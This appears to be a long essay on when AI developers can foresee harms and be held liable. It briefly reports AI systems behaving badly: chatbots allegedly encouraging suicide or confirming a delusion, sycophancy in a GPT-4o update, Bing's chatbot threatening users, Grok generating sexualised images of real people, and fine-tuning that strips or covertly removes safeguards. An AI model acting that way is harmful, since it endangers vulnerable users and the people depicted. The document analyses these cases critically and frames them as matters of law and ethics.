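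Some failures appear only when people start giving a model real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model the company trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring that follows the whole course of a task before restoring limited access. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

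Limited use can therefore make a harm foreseeable before the public is exposed to it, provided the developer is watching and prepared to stop. It is better at revealing a model's own failures than at revealing misuse. OpenAI's staff were using the model for their work, so their use could not show what a fraudster would attempt.

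## Harms that pass through other people's choices

When a fraudster uses a model to steal from someone, the developer can reply that the fraudster chose to do it. That choice is usually a better reason to hold the fraudster responsible instead of the developer than to conclude that nobody could have predicted the crime.

### Predicting what users will do

It is hard to predict whether a particular customer will commit a crime, but a developer with many customers can be fairly sure that some will, as in the earlier example of the laboratory with 50,000 customers. Those who commit crimes would be acting freely, but that does not make the estimate less accurate.

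Calculations like that one assume that people decide independently, but people copy each other, so a kind of misuse can go from rare to common within days.

Free choice does make some harms harder to foresee. Unlike floods or faulty parts, criminals look for ways around safeguards. General-purpose models also have an enormous range of uses, and Ramakrishnan argues that their developers find it far harder to anticipate misuse than the maker of a system that only diagnoses diseases. But this difficulty applies mostly to new methods and unusual aims. Developers can easily expect fraud, hacking and sexual humiliation because people have long pursued these aims.

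### Whether misuse breaks the chain

The case for excusing the developer draws on an idea that H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explored in *Causation in the Law* (1959). When someone freely and knowingly does wrong, people usually call that act the cause of the harm and treat whatever came before it as background. For example, people say an arsonist burned down a house and don't mention the shop that sold him the matches. If people are responsible only for the harms they cause, a developer is not responsible for what criminals do with its model.

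The argument assumes that the user acted freely and knew what he was doing. That is true of a criminal who breaks into a hospital. It is less clearly true of a child who confides in a chatbot or someone with delusions, and it is false of a patient who trusts a wrong diagnosis.

A harm can have more than one cause worth mentioning. If a caretaker leaves a building unlocked in an area full of burglars and one of them robs it, the caretaker was careless even though the burglar chose to steal. Hart and Honoré accepted that people can be liable for giving others an opportunity to do harm, if they had a duty to the victim to guard against it.

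American courts have often refused to excuse careless defendants just because someone else also behaved badly. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a cash prize to the first listener to catch up with a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers racing each other to reach him forced another motorist off the road, killing the motorist. The Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against the station, reasoning that the teenagers' recklessness did not excuse the station because the contest was dangerous precisely in encouraging such recklessness.

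Lawyers call a later act a superseding cause if it ends the liability of whoever was careless earlier. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to treat a third party's misuse as a superseding cause only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. This rule makes sense because the purpose of safeguards against fraud is to prevent fraud, so a developer that carelessly omits them should not be excused when fraud occurs.

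### When enabling someone else is negligent

A claim of negligent enablement alleges that the defendant carelessly gave someone else the means or opportunity to do harm. Foreseeability alone cannot establish liability, or every shop that sells kitchen knives would be liable for stabbings. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks it highly implausible that the developer should be liable simply for releasing a model that teaches well, even though it could have foreseen that a few users would turn to crime.

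Judges often rule in such cases that the defendant owed no duty. The *Restatement (Third)* gives the example of an eye-catching display beside a motorway. It is foreseeable that some drivers will look at it and crash, but putting up displays is ordinary behaviour, so a judge should consider the public consequences before letting a jury decide. For similar reasons, courts have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences.

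These rulings protect benefits that the defendant is not paid for. Suppose a user asks a model what dose of a common medicine is safe. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm would make the model refuse far too often, and many people with innocent reasons to ask would get no answer. This is Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for misuse. Under negligence law, the developer pays only if providing the information in that way was unreasonable.

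The AI researcher Andrew Ng would go further and limit liability to specific applications, exempting the general models they are built on. Ramakrishnan calls complete immunity indefensible, although he thinks judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early. His position is more convincing, because a developer that sells access to a dangerous model without checking its customers has made a choice that no application built on the model can fully correct.

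It is uncertain how courts will draw the line. *AI Liability* (barnoldlaw, 2024) reproduces the main findings of a 2024 RAND primer on American liability for large-scale AI damage, by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. According to the primer, most American courts will hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else to do harm if that misbehaviour was reasonably foreseeable. In practice, some courts require it to have been especially easy to foresee, and others sometimes refuse to impose liability even then. If criminals misused a model across the country, its developer might therefore win in one state and lose in another on the same facts.

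Courts have reached very different results in gun cases. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to shooting victims to market and distribute their guns more carefully. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), Connecticut's highest court let families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School sue over a rifle's advertising, although it rejected their claim that selling such rifles to civilians was itself negligent.

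According to the RAND primer, both sides would have evidence about foreseeability. Victims can point out that experts have discussed the misuse of AI for years and that leading developers take precautions against it. Developers can reply that many of the feared harms are new and have never happened. The developers' argument gets weaker with every incident. Ramakrishnan co-wrote both the primer and the article by van der Merwe and colleagues, so the agreement among these sources amounts to one informed opinion about questions that courts have barely begun to decide.

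### Scientists and the misuse of their work

Philosophers have had a similar debate about scientists, whose discoveries other people may misuse. Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, describes a conflict between scientists' responsibility and their freedom to run their own affairs. She argues that being a scientist doesn't exempt anyone from ordinary moral duties. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* she says scientists are responsible for the uses they intend and for some they don't. A scientist who never thinks about the plausible unintended effects of her work is negligent, and one who recognises them and does nothing is reckless.

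By this standard, a developer is negligent if it overlooks a foreseeable misuse, and reckless if it foresees the misuse but fails to take the risk seriously. A developer that foresees a risk may still reasonably do nothing, as the cricket club did, if it concludes that the risk is tiny or that every precaution would do more harm than good.

In *The Dark Side of Science*, Douglas holds that scientists are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their work, both good and bad. This symmetry applies to AI developers too. If a company takes credit when doctors use its model to find a treatment, it can't treat its connection to the harm as irrelevant when criminals use the model, since both outcomes depend on other people's choices.

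One reply is that society divides moral labour, so that scientists make discoveries while governments and the police prevent misuse. This can work if someone is actually preventing misuse. But a developer that knows no regulator examines its model before release has little reason to assume that somebody else has considered the risk. Douglas (2026) also warns that if scientists neglect these responsibilities, others must take them over, which reduces scientists' autonomy.

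Scientists can be responsible for foreseeable misuse without having to stop the work. Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, defines the dual-use problem as arising when knowledge has both good and bad uses, and the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether the project is permissible. On that definition, a scientist who foresees misuse must justify her project, which may or may not be permissible.

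### Foreseeable misuse in legislation

Legislators can settle in advance some questions that judges would otherwise decide case by case. The European Union's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, will have to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use, so they cannot leave out a risk merely because their instructions forbid the behaviour that creates it.

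The definition works best for products with a definite purpose and is less helpful for a general model, which may have no single purpose to depart from. The act has separate rules for such models and requires evaluation of those that pose "systemic risk", which it defines to include reasonably foreseeable harm to public health and safety. Regulators enforce all these duties, and a breach does not automatically entitle a victim to compensation.

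The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a more exact test. Harm inflicted by an intervening human would count as the result of a developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, reasonable changes to the design or safeguards could have prevented it, and the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence". Few individual catastrophes would have met this last condition, because "probable" is a much stricter standard than the one in ordinary negligence law, under which a risk can be foreseeable even if it will almost certainly not happen.

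The legislature later agreed to amend the act to bring it closer to California's law, so the clause is better evidence of what legislators thought fair in 2025 than of what the law now requires. Ramakrishnan describes both states' laws as requiring frontier developers to disclose their precautions against misuse of very dangerous capabilities. California's act also includes a finding that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

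A separate Californian statute forbids defendants to use an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability, so they cannot argue that the model itself was the intervening actor.

### Developers who modify the model

Many intervening actors are legitimate businesses. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes (trains further, usually on a much smaller dataset) or otherwise modifies a foundation model that somebody else built. There are probably thousands of such developers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows these modifications, grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by late that year.

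A downstream developer can make a model more capable. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung review a study in which most techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. An upstream developer that tests only the model it ships may therefore underestimate what its customers' versions will be able to do a few months later.

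Downstream developers can also weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can make a model less safe. In such cases there is no wrongdoer to blame, and the business that fine-tuned the model may not know that it is less safe. Other researchers deliberately made OpenAI's GPT-4 act on harmful instructions by covertly fine-tuning it through its API.

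The original developer is unlikely to predict every modification. Suppose it lets a university adapt its model for diagnosing rare diseases, but the university does this carelessly and a patient is misdiagnosed as a result. Ramakrishnan thinks the university may properly be liable, but doubts that any court would hold the original developer strictly liable if the developer had no reason to suspect the university would be careless. The university is also better placed to foresee the error, because it knows which patients will depend on the model. But it knows less about how the model was trained, and that knowledge may matter more if the problem is a safeguard that no longer works.

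The original developer can still foresee the main kinds of modification. Many developers' terms disclaim liability for modified versions or forbid customers from bypassing safety features, which suggests that these developers had considered those possibilities. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can also check who its customers are, restrict what they may train the model on, and leave a margin in its safety assessments for later improvements.

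A developer that releases open weights can take few of these precautions, and someone will almost certainly remove the model's safeguards. Whoever does so is an intervening actor, but a highly foreseeable one, so the developer should assess the model with the kinds of changes others are likely to make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

It can be hard to show that modifying a model caused harm, even when the modification was foreseeable. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung found surprisingly few verifiable examples of such harm, partly because news reports rarely establish whether a model had been modified. They recommend regulating upstream developers first, including by requiring them to consider likely modifications. If that proves inadequate, they would add duties for downstream developers who knowingly make significant changes to a regulated model's safeguards, or who have other reasons to think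 they have made it unacceptably dangerous.

### "Someone else would release it"

Developers often defend releasing a model by arguing that withholding it would not prevent harm, because a rival will soon release an equally good one that criminals can use in the same ways. They conclude that a developer should not be blamed for harm it could not have prevented.

There is often good evidence that a rival will catch up. For example, other groups soon replicated GPT-2. In April 2026 Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, said its newest model, which was very good at hacking, was "not a special model". He expected other companies to match it soon and Chinese open-source models to match it within a year and a half.

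Delaying the release of a model that could help people break into computers can prevent harm even if a rival publishes an identical model 18 months later. If the release would lead to 20 serious break-ins a month, waiting those 18 months would prevent up to 360 of them. Defenders could also use the time to repair flaws, which is why a developer may give the operators of critical infrastructure early access to the model.

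A rival's model may also be less useful to criminals even if it scores equally well on tests, because it may cost more, have better safeguards or require customers to prove who they are. Pointing to a closed model that refuses dangerous requests is therefore a weak justification for publishing the weights of an equally capable one.

Marginal risk gives the argument a more exact form. Let H be the expected harm if criminals have the capability, and q the chance that they will get it from somebody else anyway. Then

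marginal risk = H − qH = (1 − q)H.

If H is $100 million and q is 0.9, the release adds $10 million of expected harm. The benefits need the same discount, because a rival that would provide 90 per cent of the harm anyway would probably provide about 90 per cent of the benefit too. Developers who discount only the harms make release look better than it is. If the capability would also do $60 million of good, the release would add only $6 million of it, so releasing would still be a mistake, though a smaller one.

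The result also depends on what a release is compared with. If each of ten successive releases increases the expected harm by 5 per cent over the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the releases raise the expected harm by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). OpenAI assessed gpt-oss against the open models already available, and the next developer can include gpt-oss in its own comparison. A developer can guard against this drift by also comparing its model with what people could do at a fixed earlier date.

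Developers may also cite each other's expected releases to justify their own. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and each is 90 per cent sure that the other will publish. Each concludes that its own release adds little, so both publish. If both had held back, there would have been no harm. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference on its own.

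Courts have dealt before with harm that might have happened without the defendant. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. The state's supreme court would not let the railway escape liability just because the other fire might have done the same damage. But a hacker's victim may still have to prove that the developer's model made a difference, which will be hard if the hacker could have used several other models.

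The argument that the misuse would happen anyway is strongest when a rival's model is already available, cannot be recalled and is just as easy to misuse. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a similar point about open-source security tools, which attackers often obtain whether or not anyone publishes them. It reported a consensus among security specialists that publication helps defenders more than attackers. Ramakrishnan considers it an open question whether this also holds for AI. The argument is weakest when the developer is guessing what a competitor will do and the competitor is making the same guess about the developer. The harm is no less foreseeable in either case, because the developer has to foresee the misuse to claim that it would happen anyway.

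### Grok's images of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and available within the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, many users asked it to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. Grok posted many of the results publicly, beneath the original photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

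There had been general warnings for years. In an August 2025 article, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung give fake pornography of real people as their first example of how people misuse foundation models. Other warnings were specifically about Grok. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users were already getting Grok to undress women in photographs on X. In August *The Verge* reported that Grok's video generator had produced topless footage of the singer Taylor Swift in its "spicy" setting without being asked for nudity. Consumer groups then asked American regulators to investigate.

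By December, people had already misused xAI's own product in this way, so the company had direct evidence that it could happen. The number of images was harder to predict because users saw and copied each other's requests, and such imitation makes estimates that assume independent choices unreliable. But public replies encourage imitation, so xAI could have foreseen that the number might grow quickly.

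Users chose whom to humiliate, but that is a poor excuse for xAI, because its system made every image and could have refused. A workable precaution also seems to have existed, since X announced measures on 14 January to stop Grok from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothing. American courts generally don't accept a later precaution as proof of negligence, but they may admit it to show that the precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes this.

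Most of the risk Grok added came from making an existing capability so easy to use. Users of earlier "nudifying" services had to find one, upload a photograph and then publish the result. Grok users could create and publish an image with a single public comment, in front of the victim and her followers. The existence of those earlier services is therefore also a weak defence of Grok's release.

At least one person has sued. In January 2026, Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, filed *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp.*, alleging that Grok produced sexualised images of her without her consent.

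### When the chatbot's user dies

In some lawsuits against chatbot companies, the intervening actor is also the victim. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a free act that broke the chain of causation, except when the person was in the defendant's care or the defendant had caused their state of mind. That reasoning is harder to apply if the person spent months talking to the defendant's product.

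*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024. His mother alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot that played a fictional character and engaged him in sexual conversations. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her case, including the negligence claim. The judge found she had adequately alleged that releasing the product created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the company was careless or that the chatbot caused the death. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury will decide whether Sewell's own act broke the chain of causation.

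The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google by a day and overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. Ramakrishnan, writing in 2026, still treats these claims as allegations. In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed the death at least partly on Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, including "unforeseeable" use.

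OpenAI also relied on its terms, which barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and barred everyone from bypassing its safeguards. These rules may support an argument that Adam or his parents shared responsibility. They do little to show that the use was unforeseeable, because a company that forbids teenagers from using its service without a parent's consent has anticipated that some might. Predictably, some users will also be suicidal when millions of people confide in a chatbot.

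What the chatbot did ought to matter more. Ramakrishnan distinguishes a model that urges someone to commit suicide from one that gives accurate information to an adult who gives a believable reason for wanting it. His malfunction doctrine would cover the first case. He would set a high bar for liability in the second, but would not rule it out if the developer had neglected readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress.

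Other victims never used the product or accepted any terms. In *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in December 2025, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. His choice came between the chatbot's responses and her death, but if the allegation is true, the developer did more than supply a tool, because its product helped form the belief he acted on.

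Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026), the ten counts include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, and the state wants to hold Altman personally liable. The state alleges that OpenAI concealed serious risks and suppressed internal warnings, and that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and got children addicted to it.

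For its strict liability claim, Florida would need to persuade the court that ChatGPT counts as a product. An article in Lawfare notes that some courts have applied product liability to social media companies even when users contributed to their own injuries.

A state can also allege harm to the public as a whole, and users' choices are most predictable when many users are considered together. Its lawyers can argue that some of ChatGPT's many users were bound to be violent, suicidal or very young, without claiming that OpenAI should have identified any of them beforehand. That would help them prove foreseeability, but to hold OpenAI liable for a particular shooting, they would still have to show that the gunman would not have carried it out without ChatGPT.

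## Second-order effects and whether they can be weighed

Unlike misuse, second-order effects can come from people who never use the model. A rival may hear about a release and bring its own forward, or an employer may read about it and stop hiring graduates. The sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, lists reasons people fail to foresee such effects, and they apply well to AI developers.

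The simplest cause of unforeseen effects is ignorance. In 2019 OpenAI's staff did not know who would find language models useful, so they did not foresee the flood of low-grade commercial text. Merton added that ignorance is often reasonable, because finding out takes time and effort that people need for other things. People also make errors, especially by assuming that what worked before will work again. OpenAI made this mistake with the GPT-4o update when it relied on its standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the updated model turned out to be sycophantic.

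Sometimes people want a result so badly that they stop thinking about its other consequences, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". If Adam Raine's parents are right that OpenAI hurried GPT-4o's launch to beat Google by a day, that would be an example. Values can have the same effect. A developer who publishes a model's weights because he believes science should be open may never ask who will download them. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it describes, as when a warning leads people to prevent the harm it predicted.

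In later work Merton used "unintended" and "unanticipated" interchangeably, and most social scientists have followed him. Frank de Zwart objected in 2015 that this habit hides effects that people foresee but do not intend. His examples include China's one-child policy, which contributed to a large surplus of boys. He cites evidence that officials expected the surplus and stopped scholars from studying it, although writers often say the government failed to anticipate it. Similarly, a company that calls a race an unintended consequence of its launch has not said whether it expected one.

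### ChatGPT and the race that followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. In early February 2023 Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model. Google had worked on language models for years, but the timing leaves little doubt that it announced Bard sooner because of ChatGPT.

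OpenAI had worried about this kind of effect since at least 2018, when its charter expressed concern that the late stages of AI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, the company asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up its competitors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the launch more quietly would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI added that recent launches had shown that quiet publicity can have a limited effect when the public can easily use a new capability.

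The research behind ChatGPT is harder to judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he hoped it would lead to ways of controlling much more capable systems. After ChatGPT's success, critics argued that he and his colleagues had helped speed up the development of those systems.

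In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work, arguing that researchers need to put basic solutions into practice before they can make much progress on harder ones. Nobody can observe how an RLHF system fails until someone has built one, and few people will be interested in fixing hypothetical failures. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need some way of learning from expensive human judgments.

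He thought the harm from acceleration was small, because safety researchers made up a small share of the people advancing AI and commercial developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. Until then, they could have trained models to imitate good answers, which he believed worked nearly as well.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020 to much less excitement. He also doubted that other companies would have developed RLHF soon. Anthropic was the only other laboratory he knew of with its own RLHF system, and many former OpenAI employees had joined it.

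| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Why ChatGPT succeeded | It was easy to use, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become | RLHF accounted for at least half of its impact |
| What would have happened with simpler training | Much the same | A chatbot that was harder to control and to sell |
| How much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

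Habryka and Christiano resolved part of their disagreement by comparing figures. Habryka had guessed that ChatGPT led to $10 billion of extra investment in AI, which Christiano found unreasonable until he learned that Habryka put total investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. Christiano was then probably happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Habryka still expected a longer speed-up than Christiano did, partly because he thought this money would go more directly towards very powerful AI than most investment did. In a footnote he added much later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

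Microsoft's new Bing chatbot soon provided a rough test of whether RLHF mattered. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as evidence that simpler methods could not produce a marketable chatbot. Someone else replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not. The episode is weak evidence for either side, because outsiders were guessing how Microsoft had built the chatbot.

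It is also uncertain what each side predicted before ChatGPT. Habryka said he had been warning people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled that Christiano had thought so large an effect unlikely, but said he might be misremembering. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF, and had wanted it sooner so that he could start on the next problem. Neither quoted a forecast with a date and a number, so hindsight bias could have affected both accounts. Habryka also underestimated the effect he had warned about, and raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after seeing how fast its audience grew.

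The benefits were no easier to predict. Christiano's plans for applying RLHF to language models took about two and a half times as long as he expected. He thought the more ambitious methods would start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He considered this the best argument that his work had achieved little, because he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. A developer who accepts a risk of acceleration to help later safety research is relying on a second-order benefit, and should be as sceptical of that benefit as of the harm.

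Christiano and Habryka agreed that ChatGPT had brought powerful AI closer, but the midpoints of their estimated ranges for how much closer differ by a factor of about five. They also disagreed about whether a given amount of acceleration was bad. Habryka feared that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing laboratories, and that a race between them would make regulation harder. Another commenter suggested that large companies might instead welcome regulation because smaller competitors would struggle to afford it. Christiano thought that holding AI back would leave people underestimating it for longer, and that faster, more abrupt progress would follow. He also expected most useful safety research to come from people working with systems close to the dangerous ones.

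Before ChatGPT, a reasonable developer could have foreseen some acceleration but not its size. It is still unclear whether the acceleration did more harm than good. That uncertainty is no special defense for a developer who acts, because the one who goes ahead is usually the one most optimistic about the balance, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

### Rivals in the rulebook

Developers have since started to account for their rivals' conduct in their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the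 other developer's.

Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

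Both companies reasonably argue that if a careful developer stops while a careless one continues, the public may face nearly the same danger, with a careless company in the lead. But these clauses also make a company's reaction easier to foresee. Anyone at a rival laboratory can read in OpenAI's framework that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards might lead OpenAI to weaken its own, so the rival could not call that reaction a surprise.

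A single lapse could therefore spread. Suppose five developers have such clauses and one of them releases a dangerous model without safeguards. If each of the other four has an independent 30 per cent chance of relaxing its own safeguards in response, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. Further lapses could then become more likely, because a second lapse would give the remaining companies another reason to follow. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the offender limits the damage, but it doesn't stop standards from falling.

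### When people disagree even afterwards

A race between a few companies happens in public, but changes in employment are much harder to trace to AI, even for economists with excellent records. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their study of American workers in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*. They found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Other economists, including Lambert and Schindler, dispute how much of what has happened to young workers is due to AI.

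Nobody can observe the same labour market without AI, so economists compare workers in exposed jobs with workers in other jobs and assume that both groups would otherwise have fared alike. That assumption is doubtful for computer programmers, whose jobs are among the most exposed, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and began cutting back when interest rates rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The first version of the study, from 2025, tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm. That accounts for problems that affect a whole firm, but not for a firm's decision to cut its junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI.

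Suppose that AI caused half of a 19 per cent gap. The same data would support both one developer's prediction of "a large fall in junior hiring" and another's of "little effect on employment overall". Nobody could say how much of the fall came from any one company's release. Developers and their critics should therefore be slow to claim that events have proved them right.

A harm can be foreseeable even while people disagree about whether it has happened. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Anthropic had therefore foreseen this kind of harm before many of its later releases, whichever economists turn out to be right.

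### The cluelessness argument

If experts cannot agree on one effect in one country after several years, adding up all the effects of an act may seem hopeless. James Lenman turned this worry into an objection to consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends entirely on how good its consequences are. In his example, from *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit's mercy looks admirable, but judged by all its consequences it may have been a disaster, and he could not have known.

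The argument has five steps:

1. Whether an act is right depends on all its consequences, however remote.
2. Almost any act affects which people will later exist, and so has consequences that continue for as long as history does.
3. The consequences that we cannot foresee are therefore probably much larger than those we can.
4. We have no idea whether the unforeseeable consequences of one act are better than those of another.
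5. So we have no idea which act is right, and consequentialism cannot guide us.

The first step is consequentialism. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, points out that rejecting it doesn't remove the problem, because any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences. She explains the second step with the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay alters other pedestrians' journeys by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A few seconds' difference almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, who will do different things and have different descendants.

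People have tried to resist the third step by comparing remote effects to ripples on a pond, which shrink until they vanish. Greaves rejects the comparison, because the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation. Others suppose that the good and bad effects will cancel out. Some of them will, but the remainder tends to grow. If an act has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, the expected size of the remainder is roughly

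√(2n/π) ≈ 0.8√n.

With 10,000 effects, the remainder is typically about 80 units, far more than the value of helping one person across a road.

Greaves therefore accepts that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will turn out better than another. But we can still compare acts by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Because the probabilities are equal, these effects add nothing to the difference in expected value, which depends only on the foreseeable benefit to the old lady.

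Here, an effect is "foreseeable" if we have overall reason to think it more likely after one act than after another, even if it is very unlikely either way. A small increase in the risk of a disaster therefore counts as foreseeable, much as it did for the judges in the cricket and harbour cases.

Lenman anticipated this answer. He objected that it relies on the principle of indifference, the principle that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no evidence favouring any of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and you know nothing about its colour. You might give "red" a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not, or one tenth, if you list ten possible colours.

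Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle of indifference. People often use restricted versions, as when they expect an unfamiliar coin to land heads half the time, and the stories about the dictator are symmetrical in the same way. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, is less confident that anyone can prove the principle, but argues that no practical reasoning would work without it. This seems a sufficient answer to Lenman, since an objection that makes it irrational to prefer wearing a seat belt is not a special problem for consequentialists.

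### When the reasons do not mirror each other

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's "simple cluelessness". She thinks a second kind, "complex cluelessness", is a real problem. It arises when we have some reason to think that the further consequences of one act would tend to be much better, some reason to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

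Her main example is a charity that distributes bed nets to protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators have fairly good data for estimating how many young children's deaths the nets prevent. But saving children also affects the size of the population, both because they may later have children and because parents may have fewer children when more survive. These effects could be larger in total than the benefit to the children saved, and people disagree about whether the world has too many people or too few. Another worry is that governments face less pressure to provide health care when foreigners pay for it.

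The arguments about overpopulation and underpopulation rest on different evidence, unlike the two stories about the dictator, which were mirror images. Finding both arguments inconclusive is therefore no reason to give each a 50 per cent chance of being right. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases, and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

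A person who cannot settle on one probability might reasonably hold a range of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donation has a direct benefit of 60 units. Its indirect effects are worth either +200 or −200, and p is the probability that they are good. The expected value of donating, compared with not donating, is

60 + 200p − 200(1 − p) = 400p − 140.

Donating is worth 100 units if p is 0.6 and does 60 units of harm if p is 0.2. It breaks even at p = 0.35, so two people who agree about everything except p will reach opposite conclusions if their estimates fall on opposite sides of that value.

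Suppose the evidence narrows the probability only to between 0.2 and 0.6. Greaves considers three rules for what is then permissible. Under a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range, so the donor may either give or keep the money. Under a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any probability in the range, so neither choice is permissible. A third rule leaves it indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. Under the liberal rule, such decisions would resemble a choice between two identical bales of hay, which shouldn't trouble anyone. Greaves finds the third rule the most promising explanation of why they feel so uncomfortable.

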